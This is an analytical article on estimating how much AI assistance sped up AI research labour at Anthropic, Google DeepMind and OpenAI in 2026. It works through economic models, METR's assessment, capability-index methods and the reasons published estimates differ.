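The comparison is also difficult because companies have built their methods around their present mix of people and chips. SlowCorp would have more than 600,000 chips per employee, compared with 2,500 at NormalCorp and about one at AutomatedCorp. If SlowCorp had to switch to that ratio overnight, it would waste most of its chips. If it had always been slow, it would have automated far more of its experiments and might not fall so far behind. A fair comparison would give SlowCorp and AutomatedCorp time to adapt, and nobody has good intuitions about what they would then look like.

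Greenblatt and Lifland consider other differences between the two steps. Getting started may take up a larger share of a week than of a year, so they suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks. Losing the few best researchers may also slow progress more than raising everyone to their level would speed it up. These differences reduce the expected gain but don't eliminate it. The thought experiment is a good argument against a hard ceiling just above today's pace. However, it doesn't measure the exponent, and its conclusion depends on how badly the reader thinks SlowCorp would do.

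### What AI researchers expected

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. Forethought asked them to imagine each employee replaced by 30 AI copies with the same skills, each thinking 30 times as fast, which would provide 900 times the labour. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing as before, and the copies would run on separate compute.

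Most of the researchers said the main limit was the time it takes to run experiments. One said experiments were already waiting for computers. Even so, the researchers expected overall progress to become about 2 to 20 times as fast.

| Researcher | Speedup on a past project | Speedup on 3 to 5 years of AI progress | Speedup on 10 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 to 3 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 | |
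| 3 | 8 to 11, perhaps much more | | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | | 3 | 5 to 10 |

The researchers disagreed most about how much more they could learn from the same computing power. Their estimates of the gain ranged from 5 percent to a factor of 5 for running experiments without bugs, and from 5 percent to a factor of 10 for running them at a smaller scale wherever possible. One researcher objected that small experiments can mislead, since training a model on human feedback works for GPT-3 but might not improve GPT-2. Others pointed to work that needs little compute, such as fine-tuning and writing better prompts.

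Davidson and Houlden put the geometric mean of the researchers' overall estimates at 5, but got 14 when they combined the gains the researchers had named separately. Some of those gains probably overlap, since a better-designed experiment also wastes less time on bugs. If software accounts for half of overall progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume, an overall speedup of 5 means that software improves about ten times as fast. With their exponent of 0.6 for staff numbers, this implies a labour exponent of about 0.4.

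That is lower than Greenblatt's 0.55, but the scenario goes far beyond the range in which he trusts his formula. A labour exponent could be 0.55 for a speedup of 4 and fall as compute becomes scarcer. Forethought also recruited the five researchers through its professional networks, and thinks they best represent people who expect fairly fast progress. The interviews are evidence that people who run experiments for a living expect compute to limit them but still allow a large speedup, but five interviews are too few to determine an exponent.

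### The immediate gain and the lasting one

A labour speedup raises the pace of progress at once, but a faster company also uses up its easier ideas sooner. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a standard model from the economics of innovation in which

growth rate of efficiency = (research labour)^λ / (efficiency)^β.

Efficiency here means how much capability a company gets from a given amount of compute. The exponent λ describes how much extra labour helps at any one time, and β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With this β, every doubling of efficiency halves the pace of progress for a fixed amount of labour. Keeping the same pace then takes about 65 percent more labour.

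Suppose efficiency has been doubling every 4.5 months, the recent rate that Chan and colleagues use, while growth in staff and compute has just offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. AI then immediately doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, but its help doesn't increase after that. With a β of 1.01, the pace falls to about 1.25 times the old one after six months and below 1.1 times after a year. The company ends up permanently about one doubling, or 4.5 months, ahead of where it would have been without AI. If β were half as large, the lead would be about nine months.

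In reality the labour speedup keeps changing, because better algorithms produce better models, which speed up researchers further. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if λ is greater than β and nothing else limits it, so economists look at the ratio r = λ/β. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at such levels, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

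The estimates are uncertain, and in two of the three areas the 90 percent interval extends below 1, where progress would slow down. A λ above 1 is also suspicious, because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Compute grew along with the workforce over the years the data cover, so the estimates probably credit researchers with some of its effect. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this bias, but add that leaving out improvements made after a model's main training run could bias r down.

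Davidson and Houlden model the immediate and lasting effects separately. In the scenario with 900 times the labour, they assume an immediate software speedup of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. After adjusting for compute limits and other factors, they estimate a median r of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They therefore think progress would have a 60 percent chance of continuing to accelerate after the first jump and a 40 percent chance of slowing.

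Companies have not automated all their research, so the feedback is weaker today. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that progress would accelerate without further growth in staff or compute only if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate that each point has added 9 percent since coding agents arrived. At that rate, ten points would raise productivity about 2.4-fold, short of the fourfold rise needed.

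The 9 percent comes from engineers' reports of their own uplift and, like all such reports, may be too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising and do not rule out that it will soon pass the threshold. If a company stopped adding staff and compute before then, its progress would slow, even if AI had already made its researchers several times faster.

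## Reading the speedup off capability trends

The formulas that turn a labour speedup into faster AI progress also work in reverse. If we know how much faster a company's models are improving, and how much of that acceleration AI caused, we can work out how much faster its researchers must have become. In November 2026 METR estimated both quantities for Anthropic, and Cotra used the estimates to infer a serial labour speedup of about 10x.

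Estimating the speedup from capability trends covers everything researchers do and does not depend on how productive they feel. But it requires a measure of the pace of progress, and capability has no natural unit.

### How an index measures the pace

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, which lets people compare models that took different tests. The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and fits them to the models' scores with the formula

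expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D))),

where a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent.

If a is 0.1, a model 30 points above a benchmark's difficulty scores about 95 percent and a model 40 points above it scores about 98 percent. Near the top of a benchmark, a few faulty questions can therefore hide a ten-point difference in capability. This is a problem for AECI, Anthropic's version of the index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models are getting close to the top of more and more of AECI's benchmarks.

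The scale also affects how fast progress appears to be. Suppose a company's models gain 10 points in one year and 19 in the next. If every point represents the same amount of progress, the pace has risen by a factor of 1.9. But if the harder tasks are closer together in difficulty than their spacing on the scale implies, the 19 points may equal only 11 of the earlier ones, in which case the pace has barely changed.

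### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they also saw scores for models Anthropic had not released and the dates when most of its employees could start using each model. A company may use a model for months before customers can, so release dates alone give a misleading picture of the pace of progress. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

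In METR's main analysis, AECI scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's models had gained about as much in one year as in the two years before. The interval accounts for uncertainty in each model's score but not for the choice of models or the scale. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across tasks, its estimate of this ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Brinsa, most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

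The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, which would make its later gains look too large. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case its own trend would better reflect real ability.

METR also had evidence from outside the index, most of it not public. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

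Well-specified tasks are those that a program or a language model can grade. METR warns that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Deciding which research question to pursue is a messy task, so a model could gain many points on the index without getting much better at it.

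METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate is tentative. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share.

AI contributed mostly by assisting people. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more ideas. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon.

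### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The published assessment also gives no figures for how much AI had sped up each stage of training.

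The estimates of algorithmic progress would be especially useful for inferring a labour speedup. If Anthropic published them, outsiders would no longer have to guess how much of the overall acceleration came from better methods.

Outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. METR took no payment from Anthropic but got free use of its models for the work. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. None of this is a strong reason to distrust the conclusion, but outsiders can check only the weaker part of the evidence for it.

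Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check, and said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Her inference has three steps and begins with the doubling of progress, which she attributes mostly to AI.

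#### From overall progress to better methods

Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and its "compute multipliers", a term Anthropic has used for better methods that get more out of the same computing power. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. If methods normally supply a share w of progress, and training compute keeps growing as before, then

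pace of methods = 1 + (pace of overall progress − 1) / w.

For the overall pace of progress to double, methods must improve 2.5 times as fast if they normally supply two thirds of progress, and 3 times as fast if they supply half. Cotra estimates a speedup of about 2.5 to 3 times. She widens the range to 2 to 3 because the pace may not have quite doubled and AI may not have caused all of the change.

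This step is fairly safe. METR was confident that training compute had not grown faster than before, so most of the extra progress must have come from better methods. However, the formula assumes that each index point represents the same gain in capability. If a given improvement in methods adds more points now than it did in 2024, methods have sped up by less than Cotra thinks.

#### From better methods to labour

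Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally for finding better methods, which gives labour an exponent of 0.5 in the kind of formula Greenblatt uses. The labour speedup is then the square of the speedup in methods, so a 2 to 3 times speedup in methods implies a 4 to 9 times speedup in labour.

The result depends heavily on that exponent. Greenblatt's central value of 0.55 gives 3.5 to 7.4. He also considers 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible; 0.7 gives 2.7 to 4.8, and 0.3 gives 10 to 39. If labour and compute are strong complements, faster labour could not have doubled progress. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, which counts against strong complementarity, but the details are redacted.

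Cotra also assumes that experiment compute has grown no faster than it used to. If it has grown faster, researchers needed less of a speedup to produce the same progress.

#### Allowing for harder ideas

Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while Anthropic's human workforce keeps growing at roughly the old rate. AI therefore has to help more and more just to keep progress at its new pace. Since the faster pace had already lasted several months, Cotra reasons that the speedup by November had to be higher than 4 to 9. She suggests it was "maybe" about 10, but calls this very uncertain.

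The model Chan, Winter and colleagues used for the effects of automated research allows a rough check. With their constants, efficiency normally doubles every 4.5 months, and each doubling raises the labour needed to keep up the pace by about 65 percent. Six months at 2.5 times the normal pace produce two more doublings than usual, so holding that pace takes about 2.7 times as much labour as at the start. An initial speedup of 4 to 9 would have to rise to between 11 and 25 after six months, and to between 30 and 67 after a year.

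This check is crude because it combines their constants with Cotra's much lower exponent for labour. Still, it shows that 10 is a conservative figure if AI has been doubling the pace of progress for long. Speedups of 30 or more are hard to believe at a company whose AI cannot yet do the most important work alone. More likely, AI drove the acceleration for only part of the year, as METR thinks, or ideas are running out more slowly than the model implies.

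Cotra cites a twelvefold uplift in support. According to Brinsa, that figure came from informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff voted with emoji. METR treated it as very loose evidence.

### What METR's range implies about labour

Cotra starts from a doubling, but METR's other figures for the pace lead to very different speedups. Under Greenblatt's assumptions, methods supply two thirds of progress and labour has an exponent of 0.55, so

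labour speedup = ((3 × pace of overall progress − 1) / 2)^(1/0.55).

We calculated the labour speedups in the table by applying this formula to METR's figures. They are not estimates by METR or Greenblatt. The last two columns count only AI's share of the increase in pace. For example, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80 percent of that rise, AI alone would have raised it to 1.72.

| Pace of progress since October 2025 | Labour speedup if AI caused all of the acceleration | If AI caused 80% | If AI caused half |
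|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest alternative analysis) | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 (models from all developers) | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 1.9 (main analysis) | 4.7 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| 2.9 (highest alternative analysis) | 12 | 8.7 | 5.0 |

The first column of speedups runs from 1.3 to 12, which is wider than the range of published estimates for Anthropic, so we can't tell from the index alone whether the speedup is closer to 2 or to 10. Combining METR's main analysis with its guess of 80 percent gives a speedup of about 3.8. That is well below Cotra's figure, partly because the formula leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

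Two other omissions make these figures too low. The formula compares labour since October 2025 with labour in the earlier period, but a serial labour speedup compares it with labour without AI. If AI already made researchers 1.15 times as productive in the earlier period, the 4.7 in the table becomes 5.4. The index also gives an average over a year in which the models kept improving, so by October 2026 they were probably helping researchers more than that year's average.

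### Other causes of the acceleration

The labour speedup is smaller if other causes explain more of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, but not faster growth in the compute researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company had a strong incentive to expand experiment compute in proportion, because faster researchers have more ideas to test. He calculates that accounting for this expansion reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

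With Greenblatt's constants, methods must improve 2.35 times as fast for overall progress to run at 1.9 times the old pace. If only labour changes, it must become 4.7 times as fast. If labour and experiment compute both rise by the same factor beyond their usual growth, a factor of 2.35 for each is enough, which halves the required labour speedup.

AI's share in that case depends on how we count it. Faster labour without the extra compute would raise overall progress to 1.4 times the old pace, which accounts for 44 percent of the increase. The extra compute without AI's help would raise it to about 1.3 times, so taking AI away would remove 65 percent of the increase. And if Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers faster, AI is indirectly responsible for the whole increase. METR's 80 percent and Tadepalli's figure of less than half may therefore conflict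 less than they seem. The estimate of the labour speedup depends on how much experiment compute Anthropic added, which outsiders do not know. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety midway through the assessment.

Hiring is another possible cause, and one researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor in the speedup. Anthropic tripled in size over the past year. With the exponent of 0.7 for staff numbers, tripling the research staff would be equivalent to making everyone about 2.2 times faster. But Anthropic was also hiring before October 2025, and the old trend already includes that growth, so only hiring beyond the usual rate can explain a faster pace.

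People can also make breakthroughs that have little to do with AI assistance. In April, Anthropic attributed the jump in capability at Mythos Preview to advances its researchers had made without much help from AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear earlier acceleration in several measures of capability that seemed to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Companies train these models to work through a problem at length before answering. AI tools helped researchers much less then than they do now, so a capability index can speed up a good deal without a large speedup in research labour.

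A single breakthrough or unusually large model should raise scores once, after which they climb at the old rate, whereas help from AI should make the whole trend steeper. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models that METR included rule out a single jump at Mythos Preview, which someone could have argued for from Anthropic's public models alone. Including the unreleased models also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier system card, to 1.9.

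This is good evidence that the acceleration has lasted, but weaker evidence that AI caused it. A run of human breakthroughs or a steady increase in experiment compute would also make the trend steeper. METR had further reasons for crediting AI, but Anthropic redacted some of the evidence it used to weigh the competing explanations.

The old trend may also be a poor baseline. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger than it was. If progress in that period was a quarter slower than the company's normal pace, 1.9 times that rate is about 1.4 times the normal one, and the implied labour speedup falls from 4.7 to 2.4. A company that has fallen behind can also catch up quickly by adopting methods its competitors have shown to work.

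Finally, Anthropic's models may have improved more on the index than in general. If the company began to train more on tasks that resemble the benchmarks, scores would rise faster than usefulness. METR suggests that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, but this is only partly reassuring, because a change in Anthropic's practice after October 2025 would still affect the slope. Comparing index scores with scores on new tests that no developer had seen would help show whether its practice changed.

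### Anthropic's report of August 2026

Three months before METR's assessment, Anthropic gave its own estimate in a risk report. In the public version, it said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version, which METR could read. There, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

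METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator, using figures from the private version. It thought that describing the result as about 2 would have been more informative than below 2, though both are accurate, and a reader of the public version could easily have imagined a factor of 1.3. According to Chan and Huamani, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

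Whether progress is at twice the old pace or slightly less makes little difference to the implied labour speedup. On Greenblatt's constants, 1.9 times the old pace implies a speedup of 4.7, and twice the old pace implies 5.3. The difference matters far more for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra explains that the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the change to AI.

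METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of July 15 were low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra judged from the November assessment that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. On November 10 the company stated in its amended S-1, the filing for its share sale, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

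Estimates of the acceleration rose quickly during 2026. In April, Anthropic put the effect of AI on overall progress well below a factor of 2. In late September, according to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported a speedup of at least 1.5. He adds that Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, which implies a labour speedup of about 1.4 to 2 under Greenblatt's own constants. Some of the rise probably reflects better models, and some reflects access to data that outsiders did not have before.

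### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

If AI has made Anthropic's researchers several times faster, similar tools should have had some effect at other companies. Google DeepMind looked for such an effect and stated in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. That month it also published a safety report on its latest model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind credited this to more compute and investment in its organisation.

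The labour speedup could be above 1 even if the index is steady. With Greenblatt's constants, researchers who work 1.6 times faster raise the pace of overall progress by only 20 percent. METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so a change of 20 percent could easily go unnoticed. If ideas are also getting harder to find, AI may be keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. But Google DeepMind would probably have noticed a speedup of 5 or 10, unless something else was slowing it down.

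A month later, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to take a different view. He said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may be compatible, because AI can do a large part of the work behind each new model without making the models improve faster than before. Conditions may also have changed between the October finding and the interview. But Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement to compare with the October finding, so that finding is better evidence.

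Google DeepMind's results also show how much a company can gain by other means. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on Epoch AI's public index in October, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Only Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored higher, and Google was closer to the leaders than at any time since February. If Google DeepMind's account is right, compute and organisation were enough to close most of the gap. Similar factors could explain part of Anthropic's acceleration.

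OpenAI also tracks its own index, OpenAI ECI. In its November report, OpenAI groups the index with lines of code and numbers of experiments as measures of research output. The index is the closest of the three to overall progress, because more code and more experiments don't necessarily produce a better model. In September, OpenAI wrote that overall progress would probably not keep pace with its measures of research activity, because AI research has many potential bottlenecks.

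Indices that companies build themselves are hard to compare because each company can choose its own benchmarks and starting date. Epoch AI scores every developer's models on one scale, but its public index cannot include unreleased models. Anthropic's unreleased models were the ones that made a lasting acceleration look more likely than a single jump.

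## Why informed observers arrive at different numbers

Greenblatt estimated Anthropic's serial labour speedup at 1.55 in April 2026, and Cotra estimated it at about 10 in November. They know each other's work, and Cotra thanks Greenblatt for help with the modelling behind her figure. Part of the difference reflects seven months of AI progress at Anthropic. The rest comes from assumptions whose individual effects can be roughly estimated.

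### The estimates side by side

Besides Greenblatt, Kwa and Cotra, the AI Futures Project has published two relevant figures. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gave speedups for coding alone and cited a private estimate by Greenblatt for all research labour. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) used METR's assessment of Anthropic to estimate how much AI had sped up overall progress.

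| Date (2026) | Observer | Quantity | Figure | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | "Total factor" speedup from coding models | 1.15 to 1.2 | Judgement |
| April | Greenblatt, Redwood Research | Serial labour speedup at Anthropic | 1.55 (1.75 for research engineering) | Judgement |
| July | Kwa, METR | Serial labour speedup at Anthropic from coding agents alone | About 2.5 | Economic model of code output |
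| August | Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Coding speedup at leading AI companies | 2 | Judgement from a trial, a survey and others' estimates |
| August (date cited) | Greenblatt, Redwood Research | Speedup of AI research labour | 1.7 | Private estimate |
| November | Cotra, METR | Serial labour speedup at Anthropic | About 10 | Worked back from the pace of progress |
| November | Lifland and colleagues, AI Futures Project | Speedup of overall progress due to AI | 1.7 | METR's pace and its guess at AI's share |

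Kwa and Cotra both work at METR, but neither speaks for it. Kwa notes that others there disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did.

### Different quantities

The two figures of 1.7 in the table measure different things. Greenblatt's is a labour speedup, which under his weights makes overall progress about 1.23 times as fast. The figure from November is a speedup of overall progress, which under the same weights requires a labour speedup of about 3.7. Lifland and colleagues warn that making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger deal than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

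News reports can cause the same confusion. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. On Greenblatt's weights, this implies a labour speedup of about 5.3, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the staff work twice as fast.

Much of the gap between Amodei's figure, which he said was up from perhaps 5 percent six months earlier, and staff estimates may arise because they measure different quantities. If he meant the speedup of progress rather than of labour, his figure corresponds to a labour speedup of about 1.3 to 1.6, which is much closer to the factor of 2 that the median staff member reported that month.

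Kwa and Greenblatt also seem to disagree about how large a labour speedup would double the pace of progress. Kwa says about 3.5 and Greenblatt says about 5.3, though both use Greenblatt's formula. The figures differ because Kwa's is for algorithmic progress alone, while Greenblatt's is for overall progress, part of which comes from larger training runs. All of these disagreements are about terminology and are resolved once both sides specify which quantity they mean.

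### Different dates and models

Greenblatt made his April estimate when Mythos Preview was new, and Anthropic had better models by November. To compare the two dates, we need to know how fast the speedup was growing. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead assume that the speedup's excess over 1 grows exponentially, so a speedup of 1.5 becomes 2 when the excess doubles and 3 when it doubles again.

According to Lifland and colleagues, the coding speedup reported in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the excess over 1x doubled about every two months. Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo's own median estimate is five months, partly because he defers to Lifland and Greenblatt, who think growth has been slower.

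At a doubling time of five months, Greenblatt's 1.55 becomes about 2.5 by November, and at 3.5 months it becomes 3.2. These rates are for coding, so they may be too fast for research labour as a whole. Even at these rates, the passage of time explains a factor of only about 1.6 to 2.1 in a gap of 6.5. This part of the gap is not a disagreement, since the speedup can be low in April and higher in November, though how fast it grew in between is still a factual question.

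### Different people and different work

Greenblatt's two figures for April differ because one covers engineering and the other covers all research labour. If engineering was half of that labour and went 1.75 times as fast, then by Amdahl's law the other half must have gone about 1.4 times as fast to give an overall speedup of 1.55. Greenblatt therefore seems to think AI was already helping a good deal outside engineering, whereas Kwa assumes no such help in his main calculation.

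Lambert (2026), who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, distinguishes engineering from research in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. Lambert thinks many top researchers at AI companies expect AI to surpass them within a few years because they see models getting much better at engineering. Lambert agrees that models will soon be better than people at programming large clusters of chips, and finds it reasonable to expect pretraining research to be automated within two to three years, at least in choosing model designs and data. But in Lambert's view, easier experiments will not make the models dramatically different in nature, and good ideas will become more valuable relative to good execution.

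Lambert gives no figure for the speedup, but the argument bears on Cotra's figure. If engineering was half of the work and now takes no time, then by Amdahl's law an overall speedup of 10 requires everything else to go five times as fast. Someone who believes AI helps mainly with engineering can accept a speedup near 2 but not one near 10.

Estimates also depend on which companies they cover. METR measured a smaller acceleration when it included models from other developers, and Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup of its own. A figure for "AI companies" may therefore be well below one for Anthropic. Even if observers agreed on which people a figure should cover, they could still disagree about how much AI helps those people choose questions and judge results, which nobody has measured well.

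### Trust in self-reports

In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, while Greenblatt estimated a 1.55-fold gain for the same company. Some of that gap is a matter of definition, because staff may have had individual tasks in mind. The rest depends on how much one trusts people's impressions of their own speed.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd trusts the growth in the staff's answers, which rose from 2 in February to 4 for Mythos Preview. Todd calls this rate, about 16-fold a year, rapid. But Todd doubts the size of the answers because METR's first trial found that developers greatly overestimated their speed, and because the heaviest users dominated the survey.

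Kokotajlo combines both kinds of evidence and settles on 2. He treats 1.04, the speedup for new developers in METR's second trial, as something like a lower bound for coding, because the trial probably missed the developers who gained most. He also considers the staff's figure of 4 and Greenblatt's 1.7. Like Todd, he argues that a bias in the surveys would not distort the growth rate much unless the bias had been increasing.

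That argument would be stronger if Anthropic had asked the same people the same question each time. The growth rate also depends on the starting point. The average gain in Anthropic's August 2025 survey was 1.5, and growth from there to 4 in eight months means a doubling time of about three months instead of two. An experiment with the same staff could in principle settle this factual dispute.

### Assumptions about bottlenecks

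Cotra and the AI Futures Project published their November figures four days apart, and both started from METR's report. The 1.7 from Lifland and colleagues follows from METR's main analysis if AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration. That figure implies a labour speedup of 3.7 under Greenblatt's weights, compared with Cotra's 10.

Both figures are based on the same observations, so the dispute is mainly about models, specifically how much research depends on experiment compute and how quickly ideas become harder to find.

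Because compute also matters, two people could agree on a modest labour speedup and still disagree about how soon much better models will arrive. Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year, which on Greenblatt's weights multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year even if researchers get no faster. If compute grew eightfold over two years while the labour speedup reached 3.5, research input would be about five times as large. A company could then make very fast progress while AI's help to its staff accounted for less than half of the increase in research input.

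### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI progress to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's team, which saw Anthropic's internal data, estimated about 2 times. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration either, so the data seems to have changed its view. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, puts growth on Anthropic's index at about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards.

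Outsiders faced a similar problem with Mythos Preview in April. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the model's jump in capability to human research. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as calling these interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly". Greenblatt speculated that Anthropic had scaled up or improved pretraining. A larger training run would raise capability without any speedup in labour, so people who explained the jump differently had reason to give different estimates.

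These disputes are about facts that only some people know, but access to those facts would not settle every dispute. METR says that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers remained significantly uncertain after seeing the private evidence.

### Interests

Financial and policy interests could affect published estimates. METR and Anthropic disagreed over whether to describe the acceleration in August as about 2 or below 2, and the wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. A company with such a threshold has a reason to report a figure below it, though a company preparing to sell shares also has a reason to report a higher one. There is no evidence that either motive shaped the wording.

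Forecasters also have interests. The AI Futures Project wants the industry to pause, and high estimates help make that case. But its record does not suggest that it always picks the more alarming number. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* moved the forecast for full automation of coding about three to five years later, largely because the group had come to expect smaller speedups before then.

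An expert's interest in the result is a reason to check their figure, but it does not show whether the figure is too high or too low, or by how much. Such interests therefore make the comparison below less certain, but they do not justify adjusting any of the figures.

### The estimates converted to November 2026

We can convert the main estimates to one quantity, the serial labour speedup for all of Anthropic's research staff at the start of November 2026. This takes up to three adjustments.

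Amodei's and the AI Futures Project's figures describe progress, so Greenblatt's weights are used to convert them to labour. Kwa's figure leaves out AI's help with work other than coding. If that work went 1.3 times as fast, as in one of his examples, his 2.5 would become 2.5 × 1.3^0.5, or about 2.85. The last two columns then use the AI Futures Project's two doubling times to bring the older figures forward by nine months for Amodei, seven for Greenblatt and six for Kwa, whose data come from the second quarter.

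| Estimate | As published | As a labour speedup at the time | November 2026, excess doubling every 5 months | November 2026, excess doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, February | 1.15 to 1.2 | 1.3 to 1.6 | 2.0 to 3.1 | 2.7 to 4.6 |
| Greenblatt, April | 1.55 | 1.55 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Kwa, second quarter | 2.5 | 2.85 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | 1.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
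| Cotra, November | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

None of these observers has endorsed the converted figures. Carrying an old estimate forward also enlarges any error in it. If Greenblatt's April figure was too low by 0.3, the November figure is too low by about 0.8 at the slower rate.

The published figures range nearly ninefold, from 1.15 to 10. After conversion, they range from 2 to 10 at the slower growth rate and from 2.7 to 10 at the faster one. Greenblatt's and Cotra's estimates still differ by a factor of about four at the slower rate. The next table shows how changing one assumption at a time turns one of their estimates into the other.

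| Change | Resulting speedup | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's April estimate, carried forward at the slower rate | 2.5 | |
| Use METR's measured pace and AI's share of it instead | 3.7 | 1.5 times |
| Lower the exponent for labour from 0.55 to Cotra's 0.5 | 4.2 | 1.1 times |
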